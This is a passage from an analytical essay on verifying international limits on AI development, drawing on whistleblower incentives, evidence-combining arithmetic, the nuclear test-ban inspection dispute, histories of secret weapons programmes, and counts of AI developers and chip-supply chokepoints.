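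Some employees will know something useful without realising it. An engineer who has never heard of a violation might read the employer's declaration and see that the training code or chip allocation doesn't match the work they did. Baker and colleagues describe a low-tech way to arrange this, in which the employee reads the declaration on a computer while representatives of both sides sit in the room where they can't see the screen. The verifier then learns whether the declaration is accurate without seeing the code.

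A government might send impostors. The verifier can compare names with research publications and check whether visitors know what their jobs require, and each impostor is another person who could reveal the deception. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so only the most relevant staff could visit. But some important groups are small. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, whose skills a government might need to defeat monitoring equipment inside its chips. A verifier could give most of them a chance to speak.

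Whistleblowers also need a reason to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, based on 10–30% of the fines their information helped to produce. Rewards encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that others can confirm. Scher and Thiergart also propose guarantees of asylum and interviews by international inspectors in neutral places.

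These protections would be weakest under the governments that most worry other states. A repressive government can restrict the secret work to a small group of loyal people, watch them closely and tell each of them as little as possible. Asylum may protect an engineer who escapes, but not the parents who stay behind. Interviewees can lie, and no reliable lie detector exists. Baker and colleagues advise against developing one because governments could abuse it. They admit it is unclear whether any set of incentives would overcome a serious effort to keep staff loyal and ignorant. If AI systems took over research work, there would also be fewer people to interview.

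Still, a secret project that can employ only thoroughly vetted people, and can't let them discuss their work, will probably go more slowly, which adds to the concealment cost K. The government also has to vet more than its researchers, because an undeclared data centre needs builders, electricians, buyers and accountants.

National intelligence agencies don't need the observed state's consent, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from them rather than from its own work. Countries with weak intelligence services would have to rely on stronger ones. The weaker countries might reasonably trust the United States to look hard for Chinese violations, and China for American ones, but rivals also have a motive to exaggerate.

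### Why one trace is not a finding

An informant's tip, a hot roof or a steady electrical load is a reason for suspicion, but its strength depends on how many innocent sites would produce the same evidence. Suppose that a country has 500 sites that could hold a secret AI cluster, and that exactly one does. Observers have a source that correctly flags a violator 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. The source would wrongly flag about 25 of the 499 innocent sites, so the violator, if flagged at all, would be one of about 26 flagged sites. The chance that any particular flagged site is guilty is only about 3.5%.

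The quickest way to combine several sources is to work with odds. Before any evidence, the odds that a given site is guilty are 1 to 499. A flag is 18 times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one (0.90 ÷ 0.05), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 18:

odds of guilt after k flags = 18^k ÷ 499

Two flags give 324 to 499, or about 39%, and three give 5,832 to 499, or about 92%. But observers who wait for all their sources to agree will miss more violators:

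| Independent sources that must all flag the site | Chance that all of them flag the violator | Innocent sites that all of them flag, on average | Chance that a site they all flag is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 25 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 81% | 1.2 | 39% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.06 | 92% |

With three sources, a false accusation is unlikely, but the violator has a more than one in four chance of escaping. States that demand strong proof before acting therefore lower q and weaken the deterrent. How much proof they should demand depends partly on what a flag leads to. They can tolerate 25 false flags for every correct one if a flag leads only to a polite enquiry, but not if it leads to sanctions.

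The 92% also applies only if observers already know that a violator exists. If they think there is only a 10% chance that the country is cheating, three flags on one site raise the chance that it is guilty to just 54%. The chance is also lower when there are more candidate sites. With one violator among 10,000 sites, the low estimate for the number of data centres above 0.1 MW, three flags give about 37%, and observers need a fourth to get back above 90%. A smaller secret programme could be hidden at more sites, so observers need more traces to identify it, even though the traces it leaves are fainter.

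The multiplication by 18 works only if the sources make their mistakes independently, and many don't. For example, a cryptocurrency mine's heat, cooling plant and steady load resemble those of an AI cluster, so a thermal camera, an analyst looking at photographs and a meter at the substation could all flag it for the same reason. Suppose an innocent site that has fooled one source has a 50% chance of fooling the next, instead of 5%, while the chances of catching a guilty site are unchanged. The second and third flags then multiply the odds by only 1.8 each. The probability that the site is guilty is about 6% after two flags and 10% after three, compared with 39% and 92% if the flags were independent. A second source adds nothing if it only repeats the first, as when two agencies unknowingly rely on the same informant. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, intelligence agencies put too much weight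 on reports with this kind of weakness.

Observers therefore learn more from a different kind of evidence than from more of the same. A customs record of AI chips or a conversation with one technician would distinguish the mine from an AI cluster, although both sources cover far less than a satellite does.

Shared weaknesses also make missed violations more likely. If any one of three sources is enough to catch a violator, and each independently misses 10% of the time, all three will miss only once in a thousand times. Baker and colleagues call their verification methods "largely independent", which seems fair when they compare human sources with sensors attached to chips. It is less convincing when they compare human sources with each other. Whistleblowers, interviewees and informants may all come from the same few hundred people, and a government that frightens those people into silence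 defeats all three methods.

Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier first asks for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like the one Krass recommended for arms control. It can then concentrate its inspectors and analysts on the suspicious site, and after that ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the suspected state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, at great economic cost. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, to stop a state from committing a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. In the example of 500 sites, asking for explanations might clear most of the 26 flagged sites with little effort. But a real government may refuse even a few visits, as the United States and the Soviet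 Union found when they tried to ban nuclear tests.

### Three inspections or seven

Between 1958 and 1963 the two countries and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Explosions in the air or under water were fairly easy to recognise. Underground explosions were harder because the only signal from a deeply buried one was a seismic wave, which earthquakes also produce. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that experts then accepted just one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so the first movement should be upward at every distant station, while an earthquake's should be downward at some. When the signal was weak, nobody could be sure which way the ground had moved first.

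Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and recommended a network of about 170 stations. They expected it to identify 90% of earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT). The rest would remain suspicious, between 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. Both estimates rested on very little evidence, because the United States had conducted only one fully contained underground test.

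New American tests that autumn made the problem look far worse. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Romney had to estimate several quantities to reach that figure, and Richards and Zavales compare them with what seismologists found later:

| Quantity | Romney's estimate in 1959 | Later finding |
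|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more each year | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Lowest magnitude the Geneva network could detect reliably | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Explosion that produces magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet site |
| Earthquakes each year in the USSR and China that look like a five-kiloton explosion | 100 to 500 | about 0 |

Every error made cheating look easier. Critics of a ban also cited the physicist Albert Latter's theory that a state could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a huge cavity. A government panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. An American experiment with a cavity for a very small test went over its $3.2 million budget before construction began, even though it was conducted openly, which suggests that hiding a test this way would have been expensive.

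Seismology alone could not resolve every doubtful event, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to a sample of them. It first asked for 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes this as a 20% sample of unidentified events. By 1962, better earthquake records had cut the expected number of doubtful Soviet events of magnitude 4.75 or more to between 10 and 15 a year. The United States reduced its demand to between eight and ten inspections, then to seven. The Soviet Union had proposed three in 1960. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, it withdrew that proposal in November 1961, complaining of "NATO spies", but later offered two or three again.

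A rough calculation shows how much the choice between three and seven inspections a year mattered. Suppose that a year produces 12 doubtful events, that inspectors choose among them at random and that an inspection always recognises a test. If one of the 12 is a secret test, three inspections have a 25% chance of finding it and seven have a 58% chance. If four are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one are about 75% and 99%. The extra inspections therefore mattered most against a state that needed only one test. A state that wanted a long series to develop a new weapon would have run a considerable risk of being caught even with three inspections, though tests below magnitude 4.75 would have been harder to detect.

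The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev worried instead about what inspectors would learn. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records his view that more than three inspections would amount to spying. Burr and Montford quote a franker explanation from his memoirs: inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspectors to a similar fear.

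Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, suggested a compromise based on geography. In his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, two remote areas with little of military interest. Kennedy could accept Khrushchev's offer of three inspections for the whole country and add two for the Kuriles alone. Wiesner judged that this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere. The proposal was clever because it put the extra inspections where false alarms were common and inspectors would learn few secrets.

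Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, but the Soviet side did not change its position. There were other obstacles too. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the American negotiator William Foster warned that a quota would be useless if other rules let the host block inspections. The two sides also disagreed about whether to have three or seven automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, the same numbers as in the dispute over inspections, although Wiesner thought the stations would add little. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban even with a quota that Moscow accepted.

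War on the Rocks observes that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. This is mostly right. Seismologists could estimate how many doubtful events there would be and calculate the chance of detection under a given quota, but they could not tell Kennedy what chance was high enough. The technical estimates still mattered, because Romney's mistaken ones had made the uncertainty look much larger than it was.

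The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground. It had no provisions for verification, since each side could detect the forbidden tests with its own instruments. The Soviet Union then withdrew its offer of two or three inspections, according to a history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. By the end of the 1960s, seismology had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network or any inspections.

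## What past secret programmes show

The test-ban negotiators argued about single explosions, whereas the claim that some programmes are too large to hide is about work that goes on for years and can employ thousands of people. Six programmes make a reasonable first test of that claim: the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War, the Soviet biological weapons programme, Iraq's uranium enrichment before 1991, South Africa's nuclear bombs, Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and China's recent effort to build the most advanced chipmaking machines. South Africa's programme was much smaller than most of the others, which makes it useful for comparison.

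### How outsiders found out

The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, began in 1942 and cost about $2 billion. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts its peak staff at nearly 129,000, including soldiers, administrators and construction workers. The American public learned of it in August 1945, when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Germany's leading nuclear physicists, then prisoners in England, also learned of it that month and at first refused to believe the news.

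Soviet intelligence knew about the atomic bomb project almost from the start. Spies in Britain passed on plans for a bomb in 1941, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later reported from inside Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues also noticed that the American journal *Physical Review* was publishing fewer papers on nuclear fission. They took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible and pressed Moscow to take the possibility seriously. The Soviet Union could start its own project, though it was in no position to stop its ally's.

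With the Manhattan Project's 129,000 insiders and the lower of the two leak rates, Grimes's formula gives a 71% chance of public exposure within three years. The secret probably held because most of the staff didn't know what they were making, which is why Hagen objects to counting everyone on the payroll. The project is also poor evidence of what a government could hide today, because no satellites existed then to photograph the enormous factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

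Of the six programmes, the Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest evidence against the claim. It employed tens of thousands of people and expanded after the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, largely through Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes. Western governments had suspicions, particularly after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. It took until the 1990s for a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson to show that the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory.

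Nobody outside understood the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In response to his account, Britain and the United States privately pressed the Soviet leadership, and their experts visited several sites in 1991. In 1992, Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States. Russia's president admitted to the programme that year, but its military laboratories stayed closed to foreigners. Other governments had taken about 15 years to learn the programme's scale, and by then the weapons existed.

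If 30,000 people kept this secret for 15 years before one of them exposed it, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 1.6 in a million per person per year. That is less than half the lowest rate Grimes found in his cases, which were all American. One programme can't establish a rate for police states, but it suggests that the American rates overstate how likely leaks are there.

Iraq came close to a bomb while IAEA inspectors were visiting the country. They checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, as their rules then required, and went regularly to the research centre at Tuwaitha, where some of the secret work was going on in other buildings. Elsewhere, Iraq was building plants to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. One of its techniques was electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used and which foreign experts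 considered obsolete. The programme employed thousands of people and probably cost billions of dollars. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in January 1991, but inspectors found more than 20 after the war.

Defectors revealed much of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* recounts that two defectors were credited with the information behind the most important discoveries, and that another told Western intelligence in September 1991 where to find 25,000 documents. The paper describes this account as hard to believe and suggests there was a cover-up. A simpler explanation is that analysts missed the programme because they had not expected anyone to revive a technique from the 1940s.

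Other states could still act, but only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. If Iraq had not invaded, the old inspections might well have kept missing the programme until it was too late. The IAEA's Additional Protocol now gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) traces the protocol to this failure and to the agency's difficulties in North Korea soon afterwards. The paper observes that detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis.

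South Africa's nuclear weapons programme employed only a few hundred people at a time and, by the government's later estimate, cost R700–800 million. Even so, outsiders suspected it early. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, American images confirmed the find, and pressure from several governments made South Africa abandon the test it was preparing. It still went on to build six bombs, which it dismantled around 1990 and disclosed publicly in 1993. South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built the bombs, so inspectors had no right to look for them.

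Iran is the most encouraging case. Around 2000 it began to build a plant at Natanz for about 50,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that most countries now use to enrich uranium. An exiled opposition group revealed the site in August 2002, but American intelligence already knew about it. Iran also built a smaller plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Western agencies had followed its construction for some time before Iran declared it to the IAEA in September 2009. The American, British and French leaders announced it publicly days later, more than two years before it started enriching uranium. In both cases, other states had time to respond with sanctions, sabotage and negotiations, and the negotiations led to an agreement in 2015.

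Outsiders can find a site and later lose track of what is happening there. Israel and the United States bombed both plants in June 2025, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. The agency entered 2026 without access to either plant and could not verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade.

Unlike the other programmes, China's chipmaking project is not forbidden by any treaty. The United States and the Netherlands have tried to prevent it by blocking sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to etch the finest circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, after six years of work involving thousands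 of engineers. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip.

Many traces of the project were public or known to ASML. Huawei's recruiters had been approaching ASML employees since 2020, a Chinese institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, and a team led by a former ASML manager filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Yet in April 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. That may still prove right. People close to the project think 2030 is a realistic date for working chips, and in 2026 Reuters still reported that production was years away. The December report relied on a few anonymous insiders, and Western intelligence agencies may have known more than ASML.

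The six cases compare as follows, with Iran's two plants shown separately:

| Programme | Staff | Cost | Time before outsiders knew | What revealed it | Could others still act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Nearly 129,000 at peak | About $2 billion | Almost none for Soviet intelligence, three years for the public | Spies and missing journal papers | They could not stop it, but the Soviet Union could copy it |
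| Soviet biological weapons, early 1970s onwards | Tens of thousands | No reliable figure | Strong suspicion by 1979, true scale after about 15 years | Defectors | Only after the weapons existed |
| Iraqi enrichment, early 1980s to 1991 | Thousands | Probably billions of dollars | Almost ten years | Post-war inspections and defectors | Yes, because Iraq had lost a war |
| South African bombs, 1970s and 1980s | A few hundred at a time on the weapons | R700–800 million | Suspicion by 1977, proof in 1993 | Satellite images, then the government itself | They stopped a test but not the bombs |
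| Natanz, Iran, from about 2000 | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | About two years | Intelligence agencies and an exile group | Yes, before large-scale enrichment |
| Fordow, Iran, from about 2006 | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Three years at most | Intelligence agencies | Yes, two years before enrichment |
| Chinese EUV machines, from about 2019 | Thousands of engineers | No figure | About six years for the public | Anonymous insiders | Yes, years before production |

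### What observers misread

In every case, someone outside suspected the general aim before the work was complete. Iran's was the only case in which outsiders knew the place, the purpose and the rough scale before a plant could do what it was built to do. A large programme is therefore hard to keep completely secret, but a violator only needs other governments to remain unsure for long enough. The Soviet Union managed this with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

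The political scientist Alexander Bollfrass compared Cold War intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes with what the programmes had actually achieved. In an article for Good Authority, Bollfrass reports that the estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes, and particularly poor for those that also produced nuclear energy. A big programme has more parts to misjudge, and civilian work gives many of them an innocent explanation. Size can therefore make a programme easier to notice but harder to describe accurately. The estimates were better when IAEA inspectors were present, even though the inspectors were only checking the accounts of open installations.

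An open programme can still take other countries by surprise, as India's nuclear programme did. India's facilities were no secret, and as a democracy it produced more information than analysts could easily sort. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) describes a 1969 British assessment that ministers would have six months' warning of an atmospheric test, but that India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice. India exploded a device underground in May 1974, and neither British nor American intelligence gave warning. Both had assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An American inquiry found that the few reports pointing to a test had received little attention, partly because each intelligence collector thought the others were responsible for finding firm evidence.

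Analysts made the opposite combination of errors about Argentina. In 1978 Argentina started building a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and only about a dozen people knew of the entire project. British and West German analysts missed it. The CIA later claimed to have known of the plant since 1981, but the agency's earlier assessments don't mention it. A former Argentine official recalled that an American attaché asked to visit because of satellite images and left with the wrong impression. Argentina announced the plant in 1983, three years before it enriched any uranium. The country probably never intended to build a bomb, so the analysts who missed the plant were still mostly right about the more important question.

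The speed of secret programmes has been as hard to judge as their purpose. American agencies thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in 1953, as War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recalls, and Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides* describes a similar mistake in 2017, when American agencies that had correctly predicted the course of North Korea's programme for decades did not foresee how quickly it would advance.

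Secret programmes have sometimes gone undetected more because the intelligence work was poor than because they were well hidden. In a book that Jackson introduces in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton asks why US intelligence did so well against Germany's wartime nuclear programme and so badly against the Soviet one. He answers that Groves controlled all the intelligence work on Germany, while nobody had the same control over the work on the Soviet Union. This can't be the whole explanation, since Stalin's Soviet Union was also much harder to spy on.

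The IAEA did no better under its original inspection rules. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists seven states that sought nuclear weapons after promising under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to. Inspectors missed secret facilities in four of them (Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria), and research or purchases in Yugoslavia and South Korea. North Korea was the exception, because the first inspections showed that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Still, none of the seven acquired a bomb while it belonged to the treaty, usually because something other than inspections stopped it in time.

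In most of the six main cases, spies, defectors, exiles or talkative insiders supplied much of the decisive information. Satellites supplied it most clearly in South Africa, where they revealed a test site rather than a bomb factory. But human sources can invent things. An Iraqi defector in Germany, whom American officials called Curveball, made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States presented it to the UN Security Council as fact in February 2003.

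### Iraq in 2003 and other false alarms

The best-known false alarm preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By then Iraq had no nuclear programme and no stocks of biological or chemical weapons that justified the American warnings. It had given observers some reason for suspicion, because it had deceived inspectors before 1991 and wanted Iran to believe that it might still be dangerous. Analysts who had missed a large programme once were also anxious not to miss another. Similarly, after failing to predict India's nuclear test, analysts exaggerated India's interest in building an arsenal.

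Politics also affected intelligence assessments. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* quotes the former intelligence official Paul Pillar as saying that the agencies' 2001 survey of worldwide threats did not mention the possibility of Iraqi nuclear weapons. The alarming estimate came in October 2002, after the administration had begun to make its case against Iraq. Jewish World Review quotes an official commission's later conclusion that the agencies knew "disturbingly little" about the nuclear programmes of many dangerous states.

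A false alarm harms more than the state it accuses, because it also weakens the deterrent. The condition B > K + qL assumes that a state which keeps its promise is safe from punishment. If it faces a chance f of the same punishment despite being innocent, then honesty has an expected cost of fL, and hiding is worthwhile if

B > K + (q − f)L

Let the gain B be 100, the concealment cost K 20, the loss L 200 and the chance of discovery q 0.5. If innocent states never suffer the loss, the right-hand side is 120, which exceeds the gain, so hiding isn't worthwhile. If the chance f that an innocent state suffers the same loss is 20%, the right-hand side falls to 80 and hiding becomes worthwhile. Observers who accuse more freely will raise both q and f, and will deter fewer violators if f rises more than q.

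Researchers disagree about how often American intelligence has overestimated or underestimated nuclear programmes. For overestimation, they usually cite a 2014 study by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, which covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that a 2010 version counted nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery and Mount mainly blame policy, and Montgomery's example is North Korea, where intelligence warnings became more ominous as relations with Washington got worse.

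Bollfrass reaches almost the opposite conclusion. By the count in Good Authority, well over 90% of British and American estimates were correct, and since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) reaches a conclusion between the two. It examines almost 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Close to 80% of those that could be tested were correct, and the assessments became much more accurate after the 1950s.

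Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Montgomery and Mount give each country one verdict, while Bollfrass and Miller score individual assessments. If analysts described a country's programme correctly 19 times and exaggerated it once, just before a war, one study could count the country as an overestimate while another recorded a 95% success rate. Miller also covers only intentions, and Bollfrass's ratio leaves out the 1940s and 1950s. These differences don't fully explain a ratio of ten to one in the other direction, and Bollfrass's later account of India and Argentina describes several overestimates. The researchers must also be judging borderline cases differently.

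Some of those judgements can change with time. In 2010 Montgomery thought the American claim that North Korea had a serious uranium enrichment programme was dubious. That November, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The earlier warnings may still have exaggerated its progress, but what had looked like a false alarm was at least partly true. The safest conclusion from these counts is that both kinds of error are common enough for monitors to plan for, and that it is easier to estimate correctly what a country can do than what it will do.

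### Programmes missing from the record

All these counts, like Grimes's list of exposed conspiracies, leave out any programme that has stayed secret, which makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance each year of finding any programme that is still secret. They will take ten years on average to find each one. But a historian who looks back ten years after the programmes began will know of only 65% of them, and those will have taken an average of 4.6 years to find.

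Programmes that governments revealed for their own reasons offer a fairer sample, because they would be known even if no outsider had detected them. Outsiders had suspected South Africa's programme for 16 years before the government revealed it. Western intelligence had already uncovered Libya's purchases when Libya gave up its programme in 2003. Two of the three intelligence services that Bollfrass studied missed Argentina's plant, and the IAEA missed Yugoslavia's research. This sample is tiny, and governments choose what to reveal, but it suggests that outsiders are more likely to miss a single plant or laboratory than an entire weapons programme.

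Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain unknown. States want the bomb mainly for deterrence and prestige, and a secret bomb provides little of either. New leaders also tend to reveal what their predecessors hid. Both arguments are persuasive for nuclear weapons that a state completes and keeps, but weaker for programmes that a state abandons and for biological weapons, which governments have strong reasons to deny having. The arguments would apply to AI only if its owner gained more from revealing it than from using it secretly.

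Newer inspection systems have a good record so far. Baker reports no known major failure of the strongest system in each branch of nuclear arms control, including inspections under the Additional Protocol. In Iran, for example, environmental samples revealed man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites. But these systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, so their record is limited evidence of how reliable they are. Even a system that missed half of all violations would have a one in eight chance of catching three in a row.

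Lists of failures and successes also leave out governments that considered a secret programme but gave up the idea because they thought others would find it, which makes monitoring look less effective than it is. Historians can't count such decisions reliably, so case histories alone can't show how well large programmes can be hidden. The US National Academies avoided this problem in their work on undeclared nuclear weapons and materials. They started from the tools of detection and estimated, very roughly, the largest stockpile or production effort that those tools could miss.

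## The number of actors and the suppliers they share

The National Academies asked what one set of tools might miss in one country. An agreement has to cover every government or company that could do the work, and each of them is another chance for a violation to go unnoticed. Suppose that n actors are capable of it, that each tries to cheat with chance a while the agreement lasts, and that monitors catch a cheat in time with chance q. Any one actor then cheats successfully with chance a(1 − q). If the actors decide independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

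1 − (1 − a(1 − q))^n

If each actor has a 5% chance of trying to cheat (a) and monitors catch 90% of attempts (q), each actor has a 0.5% chance of cheating successfully. With five actors, the chance of at least one success is about 2.5%. With 200 actors it is about 63%, even though each actor is no more likely to cheat or to escape detection. To bring that back down to 2.5%, monitors would have to catch 99.75% of attempts.

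This calculation is too kind to the monitors, because it assumes that they watch the two-hundredth actor as closely as the first. With a fixed budget they can't. If each inspection has its own independent chance of finding a violation, halving the inspections per actor raises the chance of missing one from 10% to about 32% (the square root of 0.1). The last two columns below start from a budget that is just enough to catch 90% of cheats among five actors:

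| Actors | Chance that at least one escapes if q stays at 90% | q on a fixed budget | Chance that at least one escapes on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 90% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 68% | 15% |
| 20 | 10% | 44% | 43% |
| 50 | 22% | 21% | 87% |
| 200 | 63% | 6% | Over 99.9% |

If the monitoring budget is fixed, going from five actors to 20 makes it about 17 times as likely that someone escapes detection. The true effect could be worse, since more actors will try to cheat once they see how rarely anyone gets caught. But monitors don't have to divide their budget equally. Most of the 200 actors may have neither the money nor the motive to cheat, and monitors should concentrate on the dozen that have both.

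### How many actors AI has

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the five developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. All five are American, partly because Epoch AI started with the American industry, which it knows best. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* refers to six leading Chinese AI firms, which have less computing capacity. A reasonable estimate is therefore that eleven developers in two countries could train a model at or near the frontier in late 2026. With a at 5% and q at 90%, eleven actors give a 5% chance of an escape. If the American and Chinese governments each policed their own companies honestly, outsiders would have only two actors to watch, and the chance would be 1%. However, a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it through one of those companies.

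Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of the world's capacity to owners outside the main groups it tracks. Chips are often used by companies that don't own them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs.

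The supply of hardware alone would not limit the number of capable developers to eleven. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Google DeepMind and Meta used part of the remaining 12 million, but even half of that remainder would fill 60 clusters of 100,000, each as large as the leading data centres of mid-2024. Most of those chips are used for other work, such as choosing advertisements, but their owners could reassign them or rent them out.

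Regulators often count models instead of developers. The European Union's AI Act treats a model as a possible "systemic" risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that level and 22 more that it couldn't rule out. The 33 came from only 12 developers, seven of them American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months.

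The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, is also growing. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first that Epoch AI estimated to be above that level. Epoch AI projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, which means roughly 15 new models a year until 2027 and nearly 60 a year after that. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above the European threshold. The two forecasts are compatible, and both are more likely to be too low than too high because they cover only models that someone notices.

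A threshold can also miss capable developers. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a little over half the European threshold. It was among the best open-weight models, whose trained weights are published for anyone to download and run. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months by October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months.

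Anyone with a modest budget can use capabilities that only a few companies had six months earlier. Epoch AI's researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Limiting the number of developers does little to prevent this unless the limits also cover publication. Such limits can still restrict who trains the next, larger model, because training it requires chips from a very small group of suppliers.

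### Few suppliers behind many buyers

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that monitoring them reveals most buyers. If 200 companies buy from four sellers, a monitor can start with four sets of sales records instead of 200 inspections. The cost of monitoring then depends mainly on the number of sellers, and q need not fall sharply as the number of buyers grows.

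The supply chain for AI chips has several such stages. Chip factories use ASML's EUV machines to make logic chips, which do the calculations. Other factories stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant then joins the two on a thin layer of silicon. Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design most of the finished product and take much of the world's supply of its parts, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows:

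| Part or stage | Main suppliers | Share that the four designers took |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 80–85% by late 2025 |

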